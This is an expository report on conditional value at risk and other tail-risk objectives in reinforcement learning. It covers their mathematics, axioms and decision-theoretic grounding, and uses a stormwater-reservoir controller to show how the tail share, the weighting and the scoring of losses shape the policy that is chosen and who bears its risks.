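# Tail-risk objectives in reinforcement learning: human oversight and the choice of an attitude to risk

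## Reinforcement learning and the measurement of bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score better in later attempts. Standard training aims for the best average score. A designer who cares more about accidents than averages can instead aim to make the worst outcomes less bad. The usual objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

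Before anyone can train a system to avoid the worst outcomes, the designer has to specify how bad each outcome is, how rare the outcomes that training concentrates on should be, and whose harm counts. For a controller that opens and closes the gates of a stormwater reservoir, the designer must decide whether an overflow is ten or a thousand times as bad as a dry summer, whether training should concentrate on the worst storm in ten or the worst in a thousand, and whether to count damage to farmland downstream or only the utility's repair bill. CVaR has an explicit setting for the second decision, a percentage called the tail share, and whoever picks it also picks an attitude to risk. The other two decisions go into the number called the loss, where outsiders will find them harder to see.

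### Policies, episodes and the trouble with averages

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up as a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training changes the policy but cannot change how the environment responds to a given action. That response usually involves chance, so two runs of the same policy from the same starting point can end very differently.

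An episode is one complete run from start to finish. Most technical papers score an episode by the sum of its rewards, so higher is better. Because disasters are simpler to discuss with the sign reversed, this report uses the loss, a number the designer assigns to how badly the episode went, with higher meaning worse.

A policy has a distribution of possible losses, and to compare two policies someone must reduce each distribution to a single number, usually the average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards, meaning the probability-weighted average. Ranking policies by average loss alone is risk-neutral.

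Very different policies can have the same average return. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a system that decides how much pesticide a farm should use, with each episode lasting one year. The three policies in the example all earn an average of $1,000 a season, but their profits are spread very differently around that average, and a failed crop can be catastrophic for the farm.

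Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze in which maximising the average return favours the dangerous route. Reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step loses one. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a toll that averages 32 points and is occasionally far larger. Averaged over all episodes, the toll is only 6.4 points, so a policy that maximises the average return will take the short route every time. But the toll follows an exponential distribution, which implies that it averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of crossings, so the longer route is better on CVaR.

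Sometimes the bad outcome is common. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting game in which a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything every time gives the highest possible average, about 268 tokens, because a player who wins all six bets finishes with 1,024. That happens in 26% of games, and in the other 74% the player finishes with nothing.

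Engineers have long taken another approach, designing for the worst case. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, describe this as minimising the largest cost that any disturbance within stated bounds could produce, and they credit it with tremendous success in aerospace. It works where the bounds are trustworthy and stable. Where the bounds are not, or where guarding against everything makes a policy too cautious to use, Wang and Chapman see room for methods between optimising for the average and optimising for the worst case. These risk-averse methods, which include CVaR, accept a higher average loss in return for a less severe bad outcome.

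### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

L is the loss in an episode, and α is the tail share, the fraction of worst cases that the objective covers. The value at risk (VaR) is the loss at the edge of the tail, or more exactly, the smallest number that L exceeds with probability at most α. If the VaR at a 5% tail share is 40, an episode has at most a 5% chance of a loss above 40.

CVaR is the average loss within the worst α of cases. Writers in finance also call it expected shortfall. As *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes, its two ends are familiar. At a tail share of 100% it is the plain average, and as the tail share falls to zero it becomes the worst case. (Finance usually quotes the complement of α as a "confidence level", so its 95% is a tail share of 5%.)

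The definition looks awkward to compute with, since one must apparently find the edge of the tail before averaging what lies beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this. In the notation of *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025), which works with losses and uses α for the tail share, their result is equivalent to

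CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }

Here t is a trial threshold, and E[max(L − t, 0)] is the average amount by which the loss exceeds it, counting zero for episodes that stay below. The VaR is the value of t that minimizes the total, or the lowest such value if several tie. Raising t by one small unit adds one unit to the first term and reduces the second by the probability that L exceeds t, divided by α. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of episodes exceed t, and rises once fewer do. This puts the minimum at the edge of the tail, where the formula adds the VaR to the average overshoot within the tail, giving the average loss in the tail.

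The practical advantage is that nobody needs to know the VaR in advance, because an optimiser can adjust the decision and t together and find the VaR in the process. When t is fixed, the problem is to minimise an ordinary average, which standard reinforcement learning already handles.

### A choice between two options

In an invented example, option A loses 10 for certain, while option B loses 100 with probability 5% and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is 10 for A and 5 for B, so a risk-neutral designer chooses B.

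With a tail share of 10%, the worst 10% of cases under A all lose 10. Under B, half of the worst 10% are disasters and half have no loss, so their average loss is 50. The formula gives the same result. For any t between 0 and 100, it gives t + 0.05 × (100 − t)/0.10 = 50 + t/2, which has its smallest value, 50, at t = 0. A designer who minimises CVaR at this tail share therefore chooses A, even though its average loss is 5 higher than B's.

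| Tail share | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 10 | 5 | B |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 20% | 10 | 25 | A |
| 10% | 10 | 50 | A |
| 5% or less | 10 | 100 | A |

The ranking switches at a tail share of 50%. That point depends on the losses as well as the probabilities. If the designer had scored the disaster at 150 instead of 100, the ranking would switch at 75%. Severity and probability are separate questions, but a more severe outcome can offset a lower probability in the result.

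VaR gives a very different result. At a 10% tail share, A has a VaR of 10 and B has a VaR of 0, because B's disaster occurs in fewer than one case in ten and so lies wholly beyond the threshold. B is therefore preferable on VaR, and would be even if the disaster meant a loss of a hundred million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, called this a very serious shortcoming of VaR.

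The same paper settled how to compute CVaR when some probability sits exactly at the VaR, as it does for B. B has a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of no loss, so its worst 10% consists of the five percentage points of disaster and only five of the 95 points of no loss. This gives a CVaR of 50. Averaging all losses at or above the VaR, which is 0, would include every outcome and give 5, the plain average again. Averaging only losses strictly above the VaR would give 100. The distinction disappears when losses vary smoothly, but many simulated environments have only a few possible scores.

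### From finance to trained policies

CVaR came out of finance, where VaR was so well established that regulators had written it into industry rules. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have and called measures with all four "coherent". VaR is not coherent, because the VaR of two holdings together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, as if diversifying had created risk. For example, at a tail share of 6%, one copy of Option B has a VaR of 0, but two independent copies have a 9.75% chance of at least one disaster, so their joint VaR is 100. The CVaR of two holdings together never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs, and Rockafellar and Uryasev credited a proof of CVaR's coherence to the mathematician Georg Pflug. Their own contribution was the minimisation formula, which they tested on a portfolio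 of large-company shares, small-company shares and US government bonds. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2000.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) explained why portfolio methods do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. An investor's choice of portfolio generally does not affect share prices, so the same sample of market histories can be used to test any portfolio. A policy's actions, by contrast, affect what happens next, so episodes collected under an old policy do not represent a new one. In the same year, *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) called CVaR in reinforcement learning "a rather novel subject" and presented algorithms that minimised the average loss while keeping CVaR under a ceiling. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that CVaR can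 also be interpreted as the expected cost when the designer's model of the environment is wrong in the most harmful way, within a fixed limit on error.

The method of Tamar and colleagues, who presented it at a conference in 2015, remains the basic training procedure. Suppose the tail share is 5%. The trainer runs 1,000 episodes with the current policy, adds up the loss in each, and sorts them. The 50th worst loss serves as an estimate of the VaR; call it v. The trainer keeps the 50 worst episodes and discards the rest. For each one kept, the algorithm makes the actions taken in that episode a little less likely, in proportion to how far its loss exceeded v. Then it runs another 1,000 episodes with the adjusted policy and repeats. In symbols, with N episodes in a batch, the policy's parameters move against the direction

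(1/αN) × sum over the kept episodes of (L − v) × ∇ log π

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the actions it took in the episode, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. The calculation needs no model of how the environment works, only the episodes and the policy itself.

The method fails if the trainer does not subtract v. Tamar and colleagues proved that applying ordinary reinforcement learning to the worst 5% of episodes does not do the same job, and gave an example in which the error is arbitrarily large. The error arises because the edge of the tail moves as the policy changes. An episode right at the edge should get no weight, since making it rarer only lets an almost identical episode into the tail in its place.

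They tested the procedure on Tetris, the game of packing falling blocks. They changed the scoring so that clearing four lines at once earned 16 points and clearing a single line earned only 1, which rewards gambling on big clearances. At a tail share of 5%, the trained policy had a lower average score than a policy trained in the ordinary way, but a higher average over its worst 5% of games. It played differently mainly by avoiding deep wells, narrow empty columns that earn many points when the right block arrives but otherwise bring the stack closer to the top. This is a small demonstration in a game with a known score, but it shows the trade-off the objective is designed to produce, and the trained policy's behaviour is easy to understand.

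*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) still describes keeping the worst αN episodes as the common practical approach, even though learning from so few episodes is slow and gets slower as the tail share shrinks.

### Oversight and the parties to the choice

Training settles how the reservoir controller behaves when nobody interferes. People may still want to interfere, and they can do so in three ways.

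The simplest form of oversight is stopping the system, as when a duty engineer switches off the controller and works the gates by hand. The engineer needs only to notice that something is wrong, though a shutdown in the middle of a storm can itself do damage. Correcting the system means changing what the controller does while leaving it in service, for example by overriding one gate setting or retraining it with a heavier loss for overflows. This takes more knowledge, because the engineer must have some idea of what would be better. Under prior approval, the controller proposes a large release of water and waits for consent. This causes delay and takes up the engineer's attention. It also depends on deference, meaning that the system leaves a decision to a person when it could have acted alone. Evidence about one form of oversight does not settle the others, because a policy can leave the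 off switch untouched and still open the gates without approval.

The overseer is the person or body with the power to stop, correct or approve. The designer is whoever sets the objective, including the tail share and the measure of loss. The loss-bearers are the people who suffer the losses, whether or not they use the system. A water utility might be both designer and overseer and also bear some of the losses, while the households below the dam are usually only loss-bearers.

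It is easy to overlook who bears the losses, because the tail in CVaR is a share of episodes, not of people. Suppose two policies each flood ten houses in one year out of twenty. The first always floods the same ten houses, and the second floods a different ten each time. If the designer counts flooded houses as the loss, the two policies have the same CVaR at every tail share.

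## The attitude to risk that CVaR expresses

Two designers can agree on every probability and every loss in a reservoir simulator and still choose different policies. In the earlier choice between a certain loss of 10 (option A) and a 5% chance of losing 100 (option B), a designer with a tail share of 10% takes A, and one with a tail share of 60% takes B. More rainfall records would improve their estimate of how often the disaster happens, but the designers would still have to decide how many of the worst years to average over. That decision commits them to an attitude to risk, even if they think of it as a technical safety setting.

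The choice of tail share makes no difference when one policy's loss is better than another's at every tail share. Wang and Zitikis (2020) point out in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* that this happens exactly when the loss is better by second-order stochastic dominance, a standard test on which all risk-averse people agree. A designer can therefore check for this first. The tail share matters when the ranking switches, as it does for A and B at 50%.

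People seem to differ in the same way. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a 200-round game in which the chances of winning drifted over time, and estimated a tail share for each player. Allowing the tail share to fall below 100% better explained the choices of 40% of the players, many of whom had estimates below 20%. The individual estimates are rough. In simulations, the rank correlation between players' true and estimated tail shares was 0.71. Still, no single tail share fits all the players, even though they played the same game.

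### Equal weight inside the tail and none outside it

With 100 equally likely episodes, the plain average gives each one a weight of 1/100. CVaR with a tail share α of 10% gives the ten worst a weight of 1/10 each and the other 90 a weight of zero. In general, CVaR multiplies the probability of each case in the tail by 1/α and gives the rest a weight of zero.

CVaR ignores losses outside the tail, so it can rate two policies as equal even when one loses far more on average. Suppose one policy loses 50 in the worst 10% of years and nothing otherwise, while another loses 50 in the worst 10% of years and 49 in all the others. Both have a CVaR of 50 at a tail share of 10%, but their average losses are 5 and 49.1. The mean-CVaR objective, (1−λ) times the average loss plus λ times CVaR, accounts for this difference by giving ordinary years a weight of 1−λ times their probability.

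CVaR also weights all cases inside the tail equally, which is easier to overlook. At a tail share α of 10%, a 10% chance of losing 50 and a 1% chance of losing 500 both have a CVaR of 50. CVaR is risk-neutral within the tail, so it gives the most extreme disasters no extra weight beyond their size. If all the harm from two options falls inside the tail and every other case has zero loss, CVaR is the average loss divided by α, and it ranks the options exactly as the average does.

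In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma describes a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. The expected deaths are 0.003 and 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. A designer who adopted CVaR to capture that caution would need a tail share below 0.2%. At a tail share of 5%, the CVaR is 0.06 deaths for staying and 0.04 for changing, so the car still changes lanes.

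### What the coherence axioms ask a designer to accept

CVaR has the four properties that Artzner and colleagues called coherence. People in finance usually defend these properties as common sense, but each rules out some attitudes to risk that a designer might hold. Below, ρ(L) is the risk of a loss L.

Monotonicity means that if a loss X never exceeds a loss Y, then ρ(X) is at most ρ(Y). This is hard to object to, yet a popular measure, the average loss plus a multiple of its variance, fails it. Wang and Chapman compare a loss spread evenly between −1 and 1 with a certain loss of 1.2. If the variance is multiplied by four, the spread-out loss scores 1.33 and the certain loss scores 1.2, so the measure favours the certain loss even though it is always larger.

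Translation invariance means that ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any fixed amount c. Adding the same certain cost to every policy therefore does not change their ranking. A designer who accepts this property must rank the options for next month the same way whether the utility has had a good year or is already close to its limit.

Subadditivity, the property that VaR lacks, means that ρ(X + Y) is at most ρ(X) + ρ(Y). The axiom concerns sums of losses, but some harms are not additive. Flooding two hospitals may be far more than twice as bad as flooding one, if patients from the first would have gone to the second. A designer who accepts subadditivity has to include that extra harm in the loss itself.

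Positive homogeneity, the most demanding of the four axioms, requires that ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any positive k. Doubling all losses therefore doubles every policy's risk and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This is useful because a policy trained on losses in dollars will not change if the losses are re-entered in cents. Petrik gives dependence on the currency as one reason why a rival, the entropic risk measure, is often impractical. But the axiom also applies when the stakes themselves grow. At a tail share of 60%, a designer who prefers B when A costs $10 and B risks $100 must also prefer B when A costs $10 million and B risks $100 million, even if the utility could survive losing $10 million but not $100 million.

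Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, call this property "questionable from a financial point of view", because an acceptable position would remain acceptable at any size. They focus on the wider class of convex risk measures, which still reward diversification but need not scale in proportion to the position. A designer who wants to keep CVaR can instead score a bankruptcy at more than its cost in dollars. That moves part of the attitude to risk from the tail share into the loss, where fewer people will notice it.

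Many risk measures are coherent, but Wang and Zitikis found four axioms that only CVaR satisfies. One is monotonicity. Another, law invariance, means that the risk depends only on the probabilities of the different losses. The third, prudence, means that increasingly accurate estimates of a loss must not understate its risk in the limit. The fourth, "no reward for concentration", requires that, for some stress event such as a regional storm, any two losses that are both at their worst in that event have a combined risk equal to the sum of their separate risks. In 2009, for example, the S&P 500, Nasdaq and Dow Jones share indices had the same six worst trading days out of 252. At a tail share of six days in 252, or about 2.4%, CVaR therefore gives no reduction in measured risk for spreading money across the three.

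Wang and Zitikis proved that, up to a choice of units, only CVaR satisfies all four axioms. The axioms do not fix the tail share, which equals the probability of the stress event, and Wang and Zitikis leave it to the regulator to identify that event.

It is unclear whether this argument carries over to reinforcement learning. Wang and Zitikis were writing about bank capital, where the risk of each holding is an amount of money and the amounts can sensibly be added, but a designer comparing policies needs only a ranking. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, object that "no reward for concentration" is too strong for such uses and replace it with "concentration aversion". If the probabilities of each separate loss are held fixed, an evaluator with this attitude never regards a combination of losses as safer because they occur together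 in the stress event. They prove that the risk must then be some function of CVaR and the average loss. This result is more relevant to a designer, and it supports the mean-CVaR objective as well as CVaR alone.

### Rank-dependent utility and the independence test

CVaR is also a special case of a theory of choice that economists developed in the 1980s, notably John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari. In expected utility theory, the weight of an outcome is its probability. In rank-dependent utility, the weight also depends on how the outcome ranks among everything else that could have happened. For losses that are never negative, and with utility linear in the loss, the value to minimise is

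V(L) = ∫ g(P(L > x)) dx, for x from 0 upwards

The calculation applies a function g to the probability of exceeding each level of loss and adds up the results over all levels. If g(p) = p, the total is the average loss. If g(p) = min(p/α, 1), it is CVaR. Option B's loss has a 5% probability of exceeding any level below 100. At a tail share of 10%, g raises this to 50%, and the total is 50, as before. The losses themselves enter unchanged, so g alone determines the attitude to risk. Wang and Zitikis note that the risk-averse preferences in Yaari's theory are exactly the ones that can be written as mixtures of CVaRs at different tail shares.

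The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of this kind as an account of rational choice, not just of how people behave. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* summarises Buchak's version as one in which a person's decision weights are their probabilities modified by a "risk function". For CVaR, this function is zero until the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome exceeds 1−α, and then rises in a straight line to 1. CVaR is an extreme member of the family because improvements to good outcomes add no value where the function is flat. A theory that required the function to rise everywhere would exclude pure CVaR but allow a mean-CVaR objective with some weight on the average.

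Rank-dependent theories give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, anyone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if what happens otherwise is the same. CVaR violates this axiom, as options A and B show. At a tail share of 10%, A is better than B. Now suppose a random draw switches the controller on with probability 10%, and there is no loss when it stays off. Option A becomes a 10% chance of losing 10, with a CVaR of 10. Option B becomes a 0.5% chance of losing 100, with a CVaR of 0.005 × 100/0.10 = 5, so B is now better than A.

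This happens because CVaR is risk-neutral inside the tail. After the change, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which the controller runs. CVaR is the average over all of these cases, so the comparison between A and B depends only on their plain averages, 10 and 5.

An expected-utility theorist would call this a plain mistake. If the controller stays off, the choice between A and B makes no difference, so the chance of its staying off should not affect which one to install. The designer would also install B before the draw but wish for A as soon as the controller switched on. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who both argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Pettigrew also argues that expected utility theory can represent the preferences Buchak describes, and Briggs argues that people with those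 preferences lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejects all of these arguments.

The underlying disagreement is about whether a gamble has features that matter beyond its separate outcomes. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is enough for rationality but denies that it is necessary. She objects to its "global neutrality", the assumption that improving an outcome in one possible situation is worth the same whatever would happen in the others. On her view, a person may reasonably care about the spread of a gamble or how bad its worst outcome is. This would explain the switch from A to B. When the controller always runs, only A offers certainty. When it rarely runs, both options are gambles that usually result in no loss, and A no longer has the certainty that made it attractive. The Allais preferences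 follow the same pattern: people pay a premium for certainty but stop paying it once both options have become unlikely. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) defends the theory's handling of these preferences and responds to the charge that its followers are open to Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

If Buchak is right, violating independence does not by itself make a designer irrational, but this falls short of a defence of CVaR. CVaR at the 10% level weights every case in the worst 10% at ten times its probability and gives no weight to a case just outside that group. Someone can reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes without accepting those weights. Buchak's theory also concerns a person's own gambles, and a separate principle covers choices made on behalf of others.

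### How other measures treat the same losses

Expected utility theory explains caution in its own way, by diminishing marginal utility. Thoma gives the example of someone who chooses a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. This makes sense if the first £100 is worth more to the person than the next £200. Likewise, each extra unit of loss lowers utility by more than the one before.

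Thoma distinguishes risk aversion based on diminishing value from "pure" risk aversion, which remains even when every unit is worth the same. For example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The lives are equally valuable, so diminishing value cannot justify the certain rescue, but Thoma expects many people to choose it. Thoma also thinks people can reasonably disagree about how risk-averse to be. CVaR favours the certain rescue at any tail share below 75%. If the loss already measures everything that matters, CVaR expresses pure risk aversion.

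Diminishing utility may also not fully explain people's caution about money. Armendt cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If diminishing utility fully explains this refusal, the person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which is absurd. A rank-dependent theory avoids this problem. For example, an agent that maximizes CVaR with a tail share of 95% would refuse the small bet but accept the large one if the possible gain exceeded about $1,111.

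The entropic risk measure, (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], is a risk measure like CVaR, but it ranks options exactly as expected utility does when the harm of a loss grows exponentially with its size. One loss of 500 therefore gets far more weight than ten losses of 50. Economists call this attitude to risk constant absolute risk aversion, and some researchers propose training language models to have it.

The table compares the measures on the two gambles from earlier, which both have an average loss of 5. It also shows which changes can alter a ranking even when they are made to every option alike. The last column shows whether each measure satisfies the independence axiom.

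| Measure | 10% chance of losing 50 | 1% chance of losing 500 | Adding a fixed cost | Doubling every loss | Mixing in a common third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 | no | no | no |
| VaR, tail share 10% | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| CVaR, tail share 10% | 50 | 50 | no | no | yes |
| Average plus 0.01 × variance | 7.25 | 29.75 | no | yes | yes |
| Worst case | 50 | 500 | no | no | yes |
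| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | 6.3 | 90.6 | no | yes | no |
| Expected utility, harm = loss squared | 250 | 2,500 | yes | no | no |

VaR is zero for both gambles, as it was for option B. Variance distinguishes them, but it also penalises results that are better than average. Wang and Chapman therefore consider it unsuitable for flood levels, where people don't need protection from unusually low water. The worst case does not depend on how likely a loss is, so a one-in-a-million loss of 500 would score the same as a certain one.

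Only the plain average has "no" in all three of the last columns, and this result is not specific to these examples. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, studied a large family of measures that includes the average, CVaR and the entropic measure. Adding a fixed cost changes no ranking under any of them. They proved that if a larger loss never counts as less risky, requiring risk to scale with the losses leaves only CVaR, the average and weighted sums of the two. Requiring independence instead leaves only the entropic measure and the average. A designer who dislikes the switch from A to B therefore cannot remove it by adjusting the tail share, unless they set it to 100%. A designer who wants to keep independence and remain risk-averse must accept that a fixed cost or a change of scale can alter the ranking.

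### Caution about outcomes or distrust of the model

A designer could reply that they have no special dislike of bad outcomes and use CVaR because they do not trust the simulator. The mathematics gives this reply real support. Föllmer and Weber set out a standard identity, which in terms of losses is

CVaR_α(L) = max over Q of E_Q[L]

where Q is any alternative set of probabilities that multiplies the original ones by at most 1/α. At a tail share of 10%, the most harmful Q raises the probability of B's disaster from 5% to 50%, giving an average loss of 50. Option A loses 10 under every Q. So a designer who chooses A could be perfectly risk-neutral and simply worried that the disaster is up to ten times as likely as the simulator implies.

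This worry is reasonable. Föllmer and Weber cite the Turner Review, a 2009 report on the banking crisis that criticised excessive reliance on a single model built from past observations. They also treat aversion to model risk as a different attitude from ordinary risk aversion. A designer's choices between A and B would not reveal which attitude the designer has, because the two calculations give the same numbers. Gagne and Dayan's estimates are ambiguous in the same way, since the players were unsure of the chances of winning, and Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their CVaR covers both attitudes.

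The independence example can distinguish them. Suppose a random draw that everyone trusts gives the controller a 10% chance of running. A designer who distrusts only the disaster estimate will raise it from 5% to 50% and leave the 10% unchanged. A's average loss is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 and B's is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so this designer still prefers A. CVaR favours B, because the identity allows the same tenfold increase for any event, including the trusted draw. The most harmful Q raises the probability that the controller runs to 100%, which uses up the whole allowed increase and leaves the disaster probability at 5%.

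Distrust of the simulator therefore does not justify applying CVaR to the total loss, at least when some of the probabilities are well understood. A better objective for this designer would treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Petrik describes one such approach, called "soft-robust" reinforcement learning, which averages over chance events within each candidate model of the environment and then applies a risk measure across the models.

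The identity also does not describe a belief about the world, because the most harmful Q can differ between policies. Suppose wet years and dry years each have a probability of 5%. One policy loses 100 in wet years only, and another loses 100 in dry years only. At a tail share of 5%, both have a CVaR of 100, which is the first policy's expected loss if a wet year is certain and the second's if a dry year is certain. No single forecast can treat both as certain. Planning for the worst model in a set is a form of caution, and people can reject it while accepting the evidence about which models are plausible.

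Still, under the distrust reading, modellers can partly check the tail share against evidence. A tail share of 10% implies that the simulator may understate the probability of a harmful outcome by at most a factor of ten. Modellers could test this by comparing simulated and observed frequencies, preferably for years or reservoirs they did not use to build the simulator. If bad outcomes were at most twice as common as predicted, that would point to a tail share of 50%. The tail share should also rise as the simulator improves.

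For rare disasters this evidence will usually be missing. Suppose the simulator gives a dam failure a probability of one in a thousand each year, and the true figure is one in a hundred. A 60-year record would have a 55% chance of containing no failures, so a clean record is weak evidence of whether the error is twofold or tenfold. If the simulator leaves out a type of failure, it in effect gives that failure a probability of zero, and multiplying by 1/α still gives zero at any tail share.

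A designer can tell which attitude they hold by imagining that the 5% chance in option B comes from a lottery machine that everyone has inspected. If they would now choose B, they were worried about the simulator, and its track record is the right evidence. If they would still give up 10 to avoid B, they are worried about the risk itself. Better modelling will not settle the tail share in that case, and they need evidence about which risks people are willing to accept. Many designers will probably have both concerns and would do better with two separate settings, since only the allowance for model error should shrink as the data improve.

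## Choosing the tail share, the weight and the unit of loss

A designer who has decided to be cautious still has to choose numerical values for the tail share, the weight on the average if ordinary years should count too, and the loss from everything that can happen in an episode. Small changes in any of these can reverse the choice between two policies, and a tail share that sounds cautious can rank policies exactly as the average does.

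### Disasters rarer than the tail share

In another invented example, a utility is choosing between two ways of running a spillway. Option C has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing 300, and option D has a 1-in-100 chance of losing 31. Neither loses anything otherwise. C's disaster is almost ten times as large as D's, but their average annual losses are nearly equal.

| Tail share | CVaR of C | CVaR of D | Lower loss |
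|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 0.30 | 0.31 | C |
| 5% | 6 | 6.2 | C |
| 1% | 30 | 31 | C |
| 0.5% | 60 | 31 | D |
| 0.1% or less | 300 | 31 | D |

A designer who minimises the average loss over the worst 5% of years therefore chooses C, the option with the far larger disaster. Under C, disaster years make up 0.1 percentage points of that 5%, and years with no loss make up the other 4.9. Under D, the split is one point of disaster and four of no loss. Because all the harm lies inside the tail, CVaR is again the plain average multiplied by 1/α, here 20, for both options, so it ranks them in the same order as the plain averages do.

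As the tail share shrinks, D's CVaR stops rising at 1%, because every case in its tail is then a disaster. C's CVaR overtakes D's at about 0.97% and keeps rising until 0.1%.

In a real reservoir, the rest of the tail would contain ordinary bad years instead of years with no loss. This changes less than one might expect, because CVaR is still risk-neutral inside the tail. A disaster twice as far above the VaR counts only twice as much.

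Whether a tail share of 5% is cautious or reckless depends on the probabilities of the harms the designer is worried about. If those harms happen at most once in a hundred episodes, 5% is probably too large to express any special concern about the worst of them.

### The weight on the average

The mean-CVaR objective multiplies the probability of each case in the tail by (1−λ) + λ/α, where α is the tail share, and the probability of every other case by 1−λ. With α = 5% and λ = 0.5, these weights are 10.5 and 0.5, so a tail case counts 21 times as much as an equally probable case outside the tail.

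Under pure CVaR, a controller can waste water in the best 95% of years without penalty, as long as those years stay out of the tail. The mixture penalizes this waste because it weights every year by at least 1−λ times its probability. At λ = 0.99, years outside the tail are weighted at a hundredth of their probability.

The weight λ also determines how much extra average loss a designer will accept to reduce CVaR by one unit. This is at most λ/(1−λ) units, which equals one at λ = 0.5 and nine at λ = 0.9.

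A value of λ is hard to interpret without the tail share. With a tail share of 50% and λ of about 0.91, a tail case again counts 21 times as much as an ordinary one, but now half of all cases get the larger weight. Brazil's electricity authorities set λ and the tail share as a pair. Papers also define λ differently. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises CVaR plus λ times the average, while *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) uses the average plus λ times CVaR. In this report's notation, a λ of 4 corresponds to 0.2 in the first paper and 0.8 in the second.

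Adjusting the weight cannot make up for a tail share that is too large. With a tail share of 5%, C scores better than D on both the average and CVaR, so every λ selects C. With a tail share of 0.5%, any λ above about 0.0003 selects D.

### What counts as a loss

So far the losses of 300 and 31 have come from nowhere. Suppose that C's disaster costs 100 in repairs and injures 20 people, that D's costs 21 and injures one, and that the designer scores each injury as 10. Other scoring rules give other choices:

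| Scoring rule | Loss under C | Loss under D | Choice at 5% | Choice at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs plus 10 per injury | 300 | 31 | C | D |
| Repairs plus 12 per injury | 340 | 33 | D | D |
| Repairs only | 100 | 21 | C | C |
| Injuries only | 20 | 1 | D | D |
| Repairs plus 10 per injury, first 10 of the total ignored | 290 | 21 | D | D |
| Repairs plus 10 per injury, total capped at 100 | 100 | 31 | C | C |

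Multiplying every loss by the same number would not change the choice, but the loss assigned to an injury relative to a repair matters a great deal. At a tail share of 5%, the choice changes when the loss assigned to an injury passes 11 units. At 0.5%, D is better whenever that loss is above a third of a unit. A smaller tail share can therefore make the choice depend less on a value that people will find hard to agree on.

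Complaints are easier to count than injuries, but their number depends on who is annoyed and knows whom to call. A week of brown tap water might produce more complaints than a flood that injures 20 people. Any single total also leaves out who was hurt, which will matter when someone has to justify the choice to those people.

The designer must also decide which losses count as zero. The fifth rule treats the first 10 of any loss as routine maintenance, which removes a third of D's loss but only a thirtieth of C's. This is enough to reverse the choice at 5%. Capping losses has the opposite effect. A utility whose legal liability ends at 100 might reasonably record any larger loss as 100. It would then choose C at both tail shares, although the cap would not help the people injured.

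A cap on the step penalty affected the results in the maze of Greenberg and colleagues, where the agent loses one point per step for only the first 32 steps. Mead and colleagues point out that this cap gives an agent that never reaches the goal and never meets the guard a better CVaR than one that takes the short route past the guard. They removed the cap and let episodes run for up to 161 steps, which made wandering worse than the short route. The long route around the guard was best either way, but the cap had made it easier to avoid settling on the short one.

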